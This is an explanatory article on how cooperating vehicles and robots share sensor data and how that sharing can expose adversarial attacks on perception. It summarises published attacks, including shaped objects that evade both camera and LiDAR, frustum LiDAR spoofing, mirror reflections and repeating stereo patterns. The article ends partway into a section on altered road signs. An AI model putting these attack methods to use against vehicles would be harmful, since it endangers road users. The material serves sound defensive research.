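# Cooperative perception among robots as a defence against adversarial attacks on navigation

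## How robots share perception and where an attacker can enter

In cooperative perception, which many papers call collaborative perception, several robots or vehicles share what they sense to build a joint picture of the scene. These agents can be cars, drones, ground robots or roadside units, which are poles with sensors, a computer and a radio. Most published work concerns road traffic, where other vehicles block a car's view and its sensors get fewer measurements from distant objects. Sharing also lets a car check its own sensors against those of other agents, which makes it a possible defence against adversarial inputs. These are things that someone places in the world, in a sensor signal or in a message to cause perception errors.

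A car is about to turn left at a T-junction. A truck at the kerb hides a van approaching on the main road at 50 km/h. A second car, coming the other way along the main road, and a roadside unit at the corner can both see the van clearly. The turning car is the ego agent, the one that combines the others' reports and makes the decision. The second car and the roadside unit are its collaborators. *OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same scene, a left turn with roadside vehicles blocking the line of sight, to explain why cars should share what they see.

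### What the sensors measure

A camera records the colour and brightness of light from each direction. Software can read a sign or a traffic light from a single image, but it has to infer distance, which the image doesn't measure directly. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Each echo gives one point in space, and a full sweep gives a point cloud, a three-dimensional outline of the surfaces the pulses hit. LiDAR can detect a sign at the kerb but hardly any of what is printed on it.

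Radar uses radio waves and produces a coarser picture than LiDAR, but it directly measures how fast an object approaches or recedes, and it works well in bad weather. *V2X-Radar*, which presents a dataset from a car and a roadside unit that both carry radar, notes that earlier cooperative datasets focused on cameras and LiDAR. Most of the evidence on attacks and defences therefore concerns those two sensors.

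A satellite positioning receiver computes its own position from the timing of signals from several satellites, without measuring anything in its surroundings. Cars usually combine this position with data from an inertial unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Cooperative perception depends heavily on this combined data, because a robot cannot use another agent's observations without knowing where that agent was and which way it faced.

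Equipment differs between agents. *UrbanIng-V2X* (Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset recorded at three junctions in Ingolstadt. Each of the two cars had six cameras, a LiDAR with a range of up to 240 metres and a positioning system accurate to about a centimetre. The LiDARs on the roadside poles reach 45 metres at most. A roadside unit of this kind would cover the junction thoroughly but detect the van rather late.

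### From measurements to boxes

A detector is a neural network that turns measurements into boxes around objects. PointPillars, a LiDAR detector common in this field, divides the ground into small square columns and summarises the points in each column as a short list of numbers. *V2X-Real* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ran this detector with columns 40 centimetres wide. The lists form a grid seen from above, called the feature map. Further layers search the map for patterns that resemble a car, a truck or a pedestrian. For each place on the grid, the network outputs a confidence for each class and corrections to a template box of typical size. Each box is described by seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for heading. A last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes and drops the rest.

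Researchers score a box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If the van is 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the detector places its box 1 metre too far forward, the two boxes share 8 square metres and together cover 12, so the IoU is 0.67. At an offset of 2 metres, it falls to 0.43. Researchers set a threshold, often 0.5 or 0.7, and count a box as correct if its IoU is at least that high. The same offset lowers the IoU more for small objects. With an offset of 25 centimetres, the van's IoU is still 0.90, but that of a pedestrian's box half a metre wide is 0.33, which is one reason why Xiang and colleagues used thresholds of only 0.3 and 0.5.

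Average precision (AP) scores a detector over a whole test set. The evaluator sorts all predicted boxes from most to least confident and, at each correct box, records the share of boxes so far that were correct. Say a scene holds four vehicles and the detector returns four boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. The shares at the correct boxes are 1, 1 and 0.75, the missed vehicle contributes 0, and the average over the four vehicles is 0.69. Without the false box it would be 0.75. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they average, and papers often multiply AP by 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over object classes.

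Average precision (AP) gives every object in a class the same weight, so a detector can miss the one van that is about to hit the ego car and still get nearly the same score.

### One frame through the pipeline

*CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about excluding malicious agents, sets out the usual sequence in a form that fits the junction well. At the junction, the ego car is agent 0, the second car is agent 1 and the roadside unit is agent 2.

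1. **Sense and encode.** Each agent i takes its sensor data x_i and computes a feature map f_i = E(x_i), where E is the encoder, the first part of the detector.
2. **Align.** The operation W shifts and rotates the map into the ego car's coordinates. It needs T_i, the position and heading of agent i relative to the ego car.
3. **Compress and send.** The message is m_i = C(W(f_i, T_i)), where C shrinks the map to fit the radio link.
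4. **Combine.** The ego car merges its own map with the two it received: z = A(f_0, m_1, m_2).
5. **Detect.** A decoder turns the merged map into boxes, y = D(z), and the van appears in the ego car's picture although none of its own sensors picked it up.

In some systems, the receiver does the alignment after the message arrives. The arithmetic is the same and still depends on T_i.

That dependence is severe. Xu and colleagues gave their simulated cars a heading error of 2 degrees. If the second car's heading is off by that much and it sees the van 50 metres ahead, the van appears about 1.7 metres to one side in the shared picture. For a van 2 metres wide, the IoU with the true box is then about 0.07. The report counts as one missed vehicle and one false one, even though the second car detected the van.

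Timing errors do less damage, at least on a carefully synchronised system. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues estimated that, because their LiDARs scan the same object at slightly different moments, the measured positions of an object moving at 50 km/h can differ by at most 0.7 metres. With that difference, the van would still have an IoU of about 0.75.

The combining step A also affects how much harm one bad contributor can do. F-Cooper takes the largest value at each place on the grid, so a single agent that sends a large enough value overrides all the others there. AttFuse, by Xu and colleagues, computes a learned weight for each agent at each place. These weights are meant to help the network ignore noisy observations, but an attacker's message need not look noisy.

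### Early, intermediate and late fusion

The sequence above is intermediate fusion, in which agents share feature maps. In early fusion, they share raw data, and the ego agent runs one detector on all of it. In late fusion, each agent runs its own detector and shares only the resulting bounding boxes.

**Early fusion** keeps all the detail, including the few scattered points on a distant object that no single agent could recognise, but it needs a lot of bandwidth. The LiDAR that Xu and colleagues simulated produces 1.3 million points a second. At four numbers of four bytes per point, that is about 166 megabits per second, about six times the 27 megabits per second they cite for a car-to-car broadcast over 300 metres. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of some 400 publications, treats early fusion mainly as a near-upper bound on what sharing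 can achieve with ideal links and timing. An attacker who controls a participant can alter the point cloud, adding the points of a vehicle that does not exist or removing those of a real one.

Current research centres on **intermediate fusion** because feature maps compress well. Xu and colleagues shrank theirs by a factor of 4096, lost around 3 per cent in AP and calculated that sending them would take about 5 milliseconds at 27 megabits per second, which implies a message of roughly 17 kilobytes. Real radio channels also carry other traffic, and congestion delays or drops messages. An attacker at this level alters a grid of numbers that people cannot read, so a moderate change passes unnoticed, as Hu and colleagues point out in *CP-uniGuard*. They add that such an attack often requires knowledge of the network's inner workings, and that the feature maps of honest agents reduce the effect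 of cruder forgeries.

**Late fusion** needs very little bandwidth. Fifty boxes of nine numbers each, sent ten times a second, come to about 0.14 megabits per second. It also lets agents with different detectors work together. However, it cannot recover a vehicle that every local detector misses, even if the agents' combined evidence would be enough to detect it. An attacker can edit a list to move the van to another lane, delete it or add a second one. If the ego agent merges the lists by non-maximum suppression, deleting the van from one participant's list has little effect as long as another participant still reports it, but an invented vehicle goes straight into the result.

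*Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) reports that the messages specified by the standards bodies ETSI and SAE carry objects or tracks with their position, speed and size. This amounts to late fusion, so a builder who buys standard equipment gets object boxes, while much of the literature on attacks and defences assumes feature maps. The best level of fusion may also depend on the partner, and the ego car at the junction has one roadside unit and one other car as partners. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) reports that early fusion worked better for sharing with roadside units, and intermediate and late fusion for sharing between cars.

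### The datasets and the measured gain

Nearly all the results in this field come from a handful of public datasets, and four of them recur constantly.

Xu and colleagues produced OPV2V with the driving simulator CARLA. It has 11,464 frames, each with two to seven connected cars and no roadside units. V2X-Sim is also simulated, with two to five cars and a roadside unit. *V2X-ViT* (2022) criticises V2X-Sim for having a single type of road and no simulated noise. Published counts of its labelled boxes differ, with *Interruption-Aware Cooperative Perception for V2X Communication-Aided Autonomous Driving* (2023) giving 501,000 and Xiang and colleagues giving 26,600.

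DAIR-V2X was recorded on real roads in Beijing. Its cooperative part has 38,845 LiDAR frames and about 464,000 bounding boxes, according to the survey *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023). One car and one roadside unit share data. *Beyond BEV* (2025) lists a 40-channel LiDAR on the car and a 300-channel LiDAR at the roadside. V2X-Real, also recorded on real roads, has two cars and two roadside units, with 33,000 LiDAR frames and 1.2 million bounding boxes from dense city traffic.

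The number of agents in a dataset limits which defences researchers can test. DAIR-V2X has only two, so when they disagree there is no majority. V2X-Real allows at most three collaborators. Researchers therefore do much of their testing of defences that rely on outvoting a malicious agent in simulation, where they can easily add cars. *SimBEV2X* (2026), which describes its simulated dataset as the largest so far, includes up to eight cars and four roadside units. These datasets contain ordinary traffic, so researchers have to add the attacks themselves.

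Three of the papers measure how much sharing improves detection, all using the PointPillars detector and an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table gives their AP for cars in per cent, and the Ingolstadt figures also include vans.

| | OPV2V, simulated | V2X-Real, recorded | UrbanIng-V2X, recorded, unseen junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego car alone | 67.9 | 35.9 | 40.9 |
| Late fusion | 85.8 | 43.1 | 24.6 |
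| Early fusion | 89.1 | 47.6 | 41.1 |
| Best intermediate fusion | 90.8 | 60.3 | 47.6 |

The columns come from different roads and evaluation rules, so only differences within a column are very informative. In simulation, every kind of sharing helps a great deal. The Ingolstadt results, the most recent, are less encouraging. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues trained on two junctions and tested on a third. Over all classes, the best method raised mAP from 18.3 to 25.5, while late fusion lowered it to 11.1, which they attribute to the difficulty of matching the agents' separate lists of objects. For pedestrians, AP rose from 0.7 to 4.6, a large relative gain, but by this measure almost all pedestrians still went undetected.

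Much of the performance depends on having trained at the same place. One method that Chandra Sekaran and colleagues tested reached 38.2 mAP at junctions it had trained on and an average of 24.2 at new ones. Honest agents at a new junction will miss and misplace many objects, so a defence that treats disagreement as a sign of attack has to distinguish attacks from these ordinary errors.

At a crowded simulated junction, Xu and colleagues found that AP rose with each connected car but more slowly after the fourth, probably because four viewpoints already covered most of the blind spots. A fifth car may improve security more than detection, since it is useful as a check on the others even when it sees nothing new.

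### Three points of entry

An attacker can reach the ego car's decision through the world, through a sensor or position feed, or through a message.

An attacker can enter through the physical world by altering a sign at the junction or putting a specially shaped object at the roadside. Every sensor works correctly, but the detector's output is still wrong. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress that this takes little access, because the object is passive and the attacker neither breaks into a vehicle nor sends a false message.

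An attacker can enter through the **sensor or position feed** by spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. A spoofed LiDAR registers echoes from a vehicle that is not there. A spoofed satellite receiver computes the wrong position, and cooperative perception passes that error on to other robots. If the second car's computed position is off by 5 metres, the van appears 5 metres out of place in the ego car's picture, even though the second car's detector worked and the car did not falsify its report.

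An attacker may alter a message in transit, or a participant may commit what researchers call data fabrication by sending false perception data under a valid identity. A certificate shows who signed a message but not whether its content is true. Attackers can also jam the radio link, and *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* found cooperative systems vulnerable to such interference. Jamming removes shared information but doesn't add false objects, so the ego car has to rely on its own blocked view.

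Sharing perception can defend against tampering with the environment or with sensors, because an object or signal that deceives one agent may not affect the others. If the ego car's LiDAR reports a phantom vehicle in the junction, two collaborators with a view of the same spot can contradict it. The defence fails when all agents make the same mistake, as they may if a repainted sign looks wrong from every side.

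The message channel exists only because the agents share, and its messages are hardest to check where sharing is most useful. The ego car needs help with the stretch of road behind the truck, where it has no sensor data of its own. If the roadside unit reports a van there and the second car reports an empty road, the ego car can infer that at least one of them is wrong but cannot use its own sensors to determine which.

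The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack achieves its stated aim. If an attack is meant to hide the van and does so in 80 of 100 trials, the rate is 80 per cent. The rate depends on how each paper defines that aim. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a defence flagged or suppressed an honest car, and they reported rates of up to 87.76 per cent. The largest loss of AP they measured on the same benchmark was 6.0 points. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the danger.

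The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that a defence flags as attacks. A check that flags 20 of 1,000 honest messages has a rate of 2 per cent. With two honest collaborators each sending ten messages a second, the ego car would get a false alarm about every two and a half seconds. If it drops the sender each time, it keeps losing one of its two views of the van.

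## Choosing sensors and viewpoints that fail differently

Comparing two sources of data can expose an attack only if the attack affects them differently. The sources may be a camera and a LiDAR on one car, two cars on opposite sides of a junction, or readings from the same sensor at two moments. If both sources contain the same error, they agree, and the ego car treats false information as confirmed. The value of a second source therefore depends heavily on how often it fails when the first one does.

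### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose an attack hides the van at the junction from each of two checkers in 30 per cent of trials. The chance that both miss it is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

If two checkers each miss an attack 30 per cent of the time and fail independently, the attack gets past both 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the second checker fails in 80 per cent of the cases where the first does, that rises to 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8). The attack goes unnoticed almost three times as often, even though each checker on its own is as good as before.

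| Share of trials, per cent | Independent failures | Second fails in 80% of the first's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail, reports agree | 9 | 24 |
| One fails, reports conflict | 42 | 12 |
| Neither fails | 49 | 64 |

A conflict is the only sign of the attack that the ego car gets, so having fewer conflicts does not make the pair on the right the better choice. With independent failures, the attack deceives at least one checker in 51 per cent of trials, and 82 per cent of those trials produce a conflict, compared with only a third when the failures are shared.

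Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps. A third checker that fails independently of the first two lowers the rate of joint failure from 9 to 2.7 per cent. But if the third is of the same kind and fails in 80 per cent of the cases where the first two both fail, the rate falls only from 24 to about 19 per cent.

Robots with identical detectors are more likely to make the same mistakes. A trained network computes the same output from the same input whichever car it runs on, so two cars with the same network produce different outputs only if their sensors measure different things. When both cars approach an object from the same direction, their measurements are similar, and so are their mistakes. Intermediate fusion encourages the use of identical detectors because the ego car can merge feature maps most easily if every agent uses the same encoder.

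The rule for combining two reports also matters, because it can make one kind of attack easier and another harder. If the ego car accepts a vehicle when either checker reports one, an attacker has to deceive both checkers to hide the van, which works in 9 per cent of trials if they fail independently. But if phantom vehicles also deceive each checker 30 per cent of the time, a phantom gets through in 51 per cent of trials, because deceiving one checker is enough. If the ego car requires both reports, hiding the van works in 51 per cent of trials and a phantom gets through in 9 per cent.

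### Which checks can contradict which attack

The table pairs each of five attacks with each of four checkers and marks the pairs that should produce a disagreement. The marks apply when the checker has a clear view and the attacker has not prepared for that checker. The second sensor is of a different type but is on the same car, and the earlier frame is one the car recorded moments before.

| Attack | Second sensor | Second viewpoint | Earlier frame | Map |
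|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign | Rarely: LiDAR and radar cannot read it | Sometimes: the change may work only from some angles | Sometimes: it may work only at some distances | Yes, if the map lists the sign |
| Adversarial object | Sometimes: not if its shape deceives both sensors | Sometimes: more likely from a very different angle | Rarely: the object is there all along | No, if the object is temporary |
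| LiDAR spoofing | Usually: not if the false points line up with a real object | Usually: the false signal seldom reaches a second LiDAR | Yes for a sudden change, no for a gradual one | Only if the false object stands where none can be |
| False position | Yes for a sudden jump, from the inertial unit | Yes, if both agents detect the same objects | Yes for a sudden jump, no for a slow drift | Yes, if known landmarks are in view |
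| Fabricated message | Only where the ego car has a view | Only where another agent has a view | Sometimes: a vehicle cannot appear from nowhere | Only if the false object stands where none can be |

A map is a strong check on signs, which stay in place for years, but nearly useless for checking traffic cones, which a road crew may have put out that morning. Comparing with earlier frames needs no extra equipment, but it detects changes rather than errors, so it misses anything that was wrong from the start. There is a good deal of experimental evidence on adversarial objects and LiDAR spoofing, much of it about attackers who prepared for a second sensor.

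### Objects that neither camera nor LiDAR detects

Many self-driving cars combine a camera with a LiDAR, which researchers call multi-sensor fusion. As with cooperative perception, the security argument is that an attacker can't deceive every source at once, so at least one will be right. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on the driving software of the time.

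A sticker changes an object's colour, which has little effect on LiDAR readings. Cao and colleagues changed the shape instead, because shape affects both the positions of the LiDAR points and the pixels of the camera image. They shifted the surface of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car by about 3 centimetres on average. They digitally inserted each object into 100 recorded road scenes, 7 metres ahead of the vehicle, roughly the braking distance at 40 km/h.

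The detectors were two camera networks and two LiDAR networks from the open-source driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. They formed four camera-LiDAR pairs, each of which had detected the unaltered objects in every scene. A trial counted as a success only if both networks missed the altered object, so that no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it. The success rates ranged from 91 to 100 per cent. Random dents of about the same size worked in only 8 per cent of trials, so the attack depended on deliberately designing the shape, which required full knowledge of the networks.

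They also tested a toy car designed to attack one pair of networks on the other pairs. It still succeeded about 75 per cent of the time, close to the 80 per cent in the arithmetic. Some of the pairs had a network in common, so the rate for entirely different software was probably lower.

The physical tests were more modest. A LiDAR on a real car detected a full-size printed cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. To test camera and LiDAR together, Cao and colleagues built a miniature road at about one-seventh scale. Both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the ordinary cone went undetected at one. In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one every time. Nobody drove a real car with both sensors towards the object, and the study did not cover networks that learn how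 to combine data from the two sensors.

The altered cone escaped detection more than 95 per cent of the time at distances from 5 to 35 metres, in tests where the car stayed within 10 centimetres of the middle of its lane. A second car following in that lane would very likely miss the same cone, but the experiment did not test whether a car in a side street would detect it. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at very different positions, but tested neither. The defences they did test, which smoothed or compressed the sensor data or retrained a network, never brought the attack's success rate below 66 per cent.

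Few studies have examined this kind of attack. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published between 2019 and 2025, and only a few dealt with sensor fusion. One of these used objects that interfered with LiDAR, camera and radar at the same time and bypassed the checks between them. Khan and colleagues also warn that an attacker can target how a car reconciles conflicting sensor readings. In their simulation, combined infrared and LiDAR spoofing produced phantom objects that the car's fusion system accepted with high confidence.

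### False echoes and missing echoes

An attacker can fake echoes from surfaces that do not exist by sending suitably timed light pulses to a LiDAR. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied this spoofing in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, using up to 200 false points per frame, the most that earlier researchers had demonstrated. They tested eight detection systems, three that used LiDAR alone and five that combined it with a camera.

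The camera was a good check against crude attacks. When the researchers placed false points without regard to what the camera recorded, the attacks generally succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against three of the combined systems. A fourth, EPNet, did worse, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

The researchers then placed the false points directly in front of or behind a real vehicle, as seen from the car under attack. They call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that projects onto one box in a camera image. The two sensors appear to agree because the camera image shows a vehicle in that direction, and a single camera can't measure distance to reveal that the LiDAR has put the vehicle in the wrong place.

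Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on recorded road scenes. For vehicles 15 to 40 metres away, they could nearly always find some number and placement of points that created a false object, whichever detector they attacked. For all but one of the detectors, this remained true up to 60 metres. These results count the vehicles for which some attack worked, so the success rate of a single attempt would be lower. Suitable false points also made all the detectors except EPNet miss about half of the real vehicles at 35 metres.

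Defences designed for the cruder attacks did badly. CARLO, which checks whether laser beams seem to pass through a solid object, let through at least 92 per cent of the frustum attacks. ShadowCatcher, which examines the region behind an object, where a real obstacle would leave few echoes, stopped more of them. But it also rejected 64 to 97 per cent of the real objects on the four combined detectors for which the researchers give figures.

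Comparing detections with earlier frames also failed, because the attacker could move the false object gradually. Driving software tracks each vehicle over time and rejects detections too far from the vehicle's expected path. In one simulated sequence, the tracker accepted eight of ten false detections over two seconds and then predicted a collision about a second later. In another, five false positions within one second made the car ahead seem to pull away, which would make adaptive cruise control speed up. When the researchers fed a similar attack to Apollo, the simulated car made an emergency stop in its lane.

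In the physical demonstration, the victim and the laser were both parked, although the vehicle between them sometimes moved. Keeping a laser aimed at a moving car's LiDAR was still an unsolved engineering problem. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy* (2025), Hallyburton's doctoral dissertation, concludes from this line of work that LiDAR belongs to a vehicle's trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure can undermine the security of the whole system.

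A well-placed second viewpoint should expose a frustum attack, because the false points line up with the real vehicle only from certain positions. Suppose the real vehicle is 25 metres ahead of the ego car and the false one is 32 metres ahead in exactly the same direction. From a roadside unit level with the real vehicle and 15 metres to one side, the two positions are 25 degrees apart, and the unit detects empty road at the false one. A collaborator across the road is therefore a much better check on distance than one in the same lane, such as a car 10 metres behind the ego car, because the two positions still line up from that car's camera.

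*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) proposes a defence in which neighbouring cars share their viewpoints by exchanging point clouds. The defence relies on the observation that the spoofing hardware demonstrated by then could target only one LiDAR at a time. To deceive several cars convincingly, an attacker would need several closely coordinated devices.

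Mirrors weaken that assumption. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the car's own laser pulses, so the attack needed no transmitter. If a pulse travels 8 metres to a mirror and another 5 metres to a wall, and returns the same way, the LiDAR registers a surface 13 metres away in the original direction, behind the mirror. A mirror can also hide an object, such as a traffic cone, by deflecting the pulses that would have hit it. On a real vehicle running the Autoware driving software, the false points corrupted the occupancy map, a grid that marks areas of the ground as free or occupied. They also produced false detections and triggered emergency braking.

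A mirror stays in place and affects any LiDAR whose pulses reach it, so the attacker no longer needs a separate device for each car. A second viewpoint still helps, because agents at different angles will mostly get different reflections or none. The camera may be a weaker check here than it is against false laser pulses, because it also picks up a reflection from the mirror. Yahia and colleagues discuss thermal imaging and sensor fusion as possible defences and point out limitations of both under real conditions.

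### Distance from two cameras

A stereo camera seems to fill the gap that the frustum attack exploits, because it measures distance. Software finds the same point in the images from two side-by-side lenses and measures how far it shifts sideways between them. The distance is f × B / d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing of the lenses and d is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an object 7 metres away shifts by 12 pixels.

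The calculation goes wrong if the software matches the wrong points, which is more likely on repetitive surfaces. For example, if a fence is 7 metres away and its bars repeat every 4 pixels in the image, software that matches a bar with its neighbour measures a shift of 8 or 16 pixels instead of 12, and puts the fence at 10.5 or 5.25 metres.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) report that simple repeating patterns give an attacker fine control over this error. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered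 vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. In the same article, Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, notes that such errors can also occur without an attacker.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found the weakness in both conventional matching software and neural networks. They tested two conventional algorithms, three networks, a second commercial camera and SGM-DDC, a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR. The shifts of 20 and 12 metres are for the ZED2 alone, so they do not show how far LiDAR data would limit the error.

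*DepthVanish* (2025) had earlier found almost no effect from a patch that simply repeated a pattern, with an estimated distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute the effect they observed to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. A study that does not closely reproduce the sampling and calibration could miss this effect, which might explain the different results.

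Running different stereo software on each car is a good defence against a pattern tuned to one network. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) finds that existing patch attacks transfer poorly between different stereo networks. Varying the software does little against the repeating patterns, because they make the images themselves ambiguous, and all stereo software has to match two images in some form.

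Cooperating cars can sometimes detect this mistake even when both make it, because the size of the error depends on a car's distance from the fence. If a second car 14 metres from the fence matched each bar with its neighbour as the first did, it would put the fence at 21 metres. Its estimate would be 7 metres too far and the first car's 3.5 metres too far, so the two reports would conflict once the ego car put them on the same map. Cars at equal distances from the fence would get no such warning.

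Other patterns depend less on the car's position. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) presents a camouflage that covers an object's surface and makes it blend into the background from various viewpoints. It caused a complete driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. Rampazzi's group developed software that recognises the repeating patterns and keeps the system from choosing a wrong distance, and tested it in simulation and on a real vehicle. The software removes a cause of error on each car, which a collaborator with the same camera cannot do.

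### Radar and thermal cameras

Darkness or a sticker on a bumper hardly affects radar, so it seems ideal for checking what a camera detects. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested how much radar helps in five published models that combine the two sensors. They corrupted one sensor's data at a time, applying eight kinds of distortion, mostly blurs, to recorded camera images and altering the radar data in three ways.

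CRN, the better of the two object detectors in the test, lost much more accuracy to image blur than to the radar attacks. Moderate vertical blur lowered its mAP from 47.3 to 36.1. In a separate evaluation of the radar attacks, which had a higher baseline, removing 70 per cent of the radar points lowered mAP from 57.5 to 55.9, and adding 50 per cent more points, all of them false, lowered it to 53.7.

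Zhou and colleagues report that even the weakest vertical blur raised the error of the most sensitive depth-estimation model by 251 per cent. In the other models, the error rose by between 37 and 104 per cent, which is still a large increase given that the radar was working perfectly.

The models commonly find candidate objects in the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match a candidate. This filters out most phantoms created by false radar data, but it also explains why radar gives the models so little protection. If a distorted image yields no candidate for a real car, the correct radar measurement of that car may go unused. Builders who want radar as a check should let it detect objects on its own and compare the results afterwards. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend explicit consistency checks between the sensors and separate estimates of each sensor's reliability.

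The camera attacks may have a larger effect than the mAP scores reflect, because the researchers distorted only the front camera's images and the cars in this dataset have six cameras. The scores of both detectors level off at almost the same value under several strong attacks, as one would expect if detection ahead had largely failed while the other views stayed intact. However, a blur degrades the whole image, so it is easier to notice than an attack that hides one vehicle.

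Thermal cameras record heat, so they can detect a pedestrian in the dark, but they have their own weaknesses. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks on thermal sensing, cites an experiment in which researchers manipulated how commercial thermal cameras process temperatures. Mean average precision fell by about 50 per cent for thermal pedestrian detection and by about 45 per cent when an ordinary camera supplemented the thermal one. These figures suggest that adding the ordinary camera recovered very little of the lost precision.

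The survey describes night and glare as particularly dangerous for simple fusion systems, which then rely on the thermal camera because the ordinary image is useless. A false heat source can then dominate the result. The problem is more the loss of the ordinary camera as a check than a flaw in thermal cameras. A car with two working sensors by day may have only one at night, and it should lower its confidence accordingly.

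An attacker can also design one object to fool both kinds of camera. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing that hides its wearer from visible-light and thermal detectors. In tests at several viewing angles and distances, it worked against systems that combine the two kinds of data at an early, middle or late stage, and against two independent detectors. The clothing is the thermal counterpart to the altered traffic cone, and a harder case for cooperating robots because it worked from several sides.

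### What variety buys and what it costs

Using different types of sensor makes attacks harder. False LiDAR points placed without regard to the camera failed against most of the systems that combined both sensors, and the successful attacks on two sensors needed either a specially designed object or careful alignment with something real. Using different networks helps less reliably. The altered toy car still worked against other pairs of networks in about three quarters of trials, while the stereo patches transferred poorly. A different network name or version number doesn't guarantee independent failures, so a builder has to measure how often the second network fails on inputs that fooled the first.

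Detectors that fail differently also disagree more often in ordinary traffic. Suppose two detectors each miss 20 per cent of vehicles with no attack under way. If they fail independently, they disagree about 32 per cent of vehicles. If the second misses 80 per cent of the vehicles that the first misses, they disagree about only 8 per cent. The independent pair is better at exposing attacks, but a defence that treated every conflict as a sign of attack would be unusable with it, because it produces four times as many false alarms. Designers can make each detector more accurate, or require a conflict to persist over several frames, which delays the response to a real attack.

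Agents with different encoders also produce feature maps that cannot be combined directly. Developers have to train a translation between them or use late fusion, which performed poorly at the unseen junction in Ingolstadt. Each additional type of sensor needs calibration, and each pair of detector types needs its own test of joint failure, so four types require six tests.

None of these experiments compares a second sensor type with a second viewpoint under the same attack. The choice between them depends on which attack the builder expects. A different type of sensor is the natural check on a pattern that exists only in colour, such as painted camouflage, and a viewpoint well off to the side is the natural check on false distances and on laser spoofing aimed at one car. Neither has yet proved sufficient against an object shaped to deceive several sensors from several sides.

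### The coverage problem

All these comparisons require two agents that can observe the same place. Often only one collaborator can see behind the truck, where the ego car most needs help, so no other agent can check its report.

To estimate how common this is, assume that each collaborator has a fixed chance, independent of the others, of a clear view of the stretch of road behind the truck. The table gives the percentage chance that none, exactly one, or two or more of them see it.

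| Chance of a clear view | Collaborators | Nobody | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 25 | 69 |
| 20% | 2 | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 41 | 41 | 18 |
| 20% | 8 | 17 | 34 | 50 |

If two collaborators each have a 50 per cent chance of seeing an area hidden from the ego car, at least one sees it in 75 per cent of cases, but in two thirds of those the ego car depends on a single collaborator. If the chance is 20 per cent, it takes eight collaborators for at least two to see the area about half the time. To outvote one dishonest agent, the ego car needs three collaborators that can see the area, and a group of four with a 20 per cent chance each provides three in only about 3 per cent of cases. These figures assume that the chances are independent. Real traffic is probably worse, since one truck often blocks the view of several cars at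 once.

The count must also leave out any agent that reports no van, unless that agent is known to have had the spot in view. A plain list of detected objects does not show whether the agent saw an empty road or could not see the road at all.

Builders can reduce the problem where they control the viewpoints. Two roadside units on opposite corners can watch the same approach from different sides, and a planner can check in advance where their views overlap. The overlap has to reach far enough up the road. The roadside LiDARs in Ingolstadt have a maximum range of 45 metres, which a van at 50 km/h covers in just over three seconds.

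Earlier observations can briefly substitute for a second agent's current view. At 50 km/h, the van takes about 2.2 seconds to cross a 30-metre stretch of road that only one agent can see. The ego car can check whether another agent tracked the van before it entered that stretch, and whether it leaves at about the expected time. The method fails for a vehicle that was parked there or pulled out of a driveway, and it gives the attacker a reason to place a false object where no second agent has looked.

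## Checking an altered road sign

Several agents can observe a road sign more easily than a van behind a truck, because the sign stays in place and every car on that road passes it. But those cars may all misread it in the same way. The best-known demonstration of such a misreading is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), in which black and white stickers resembling graffiti made a neural network classify a real stop sign as a speed limit sign.

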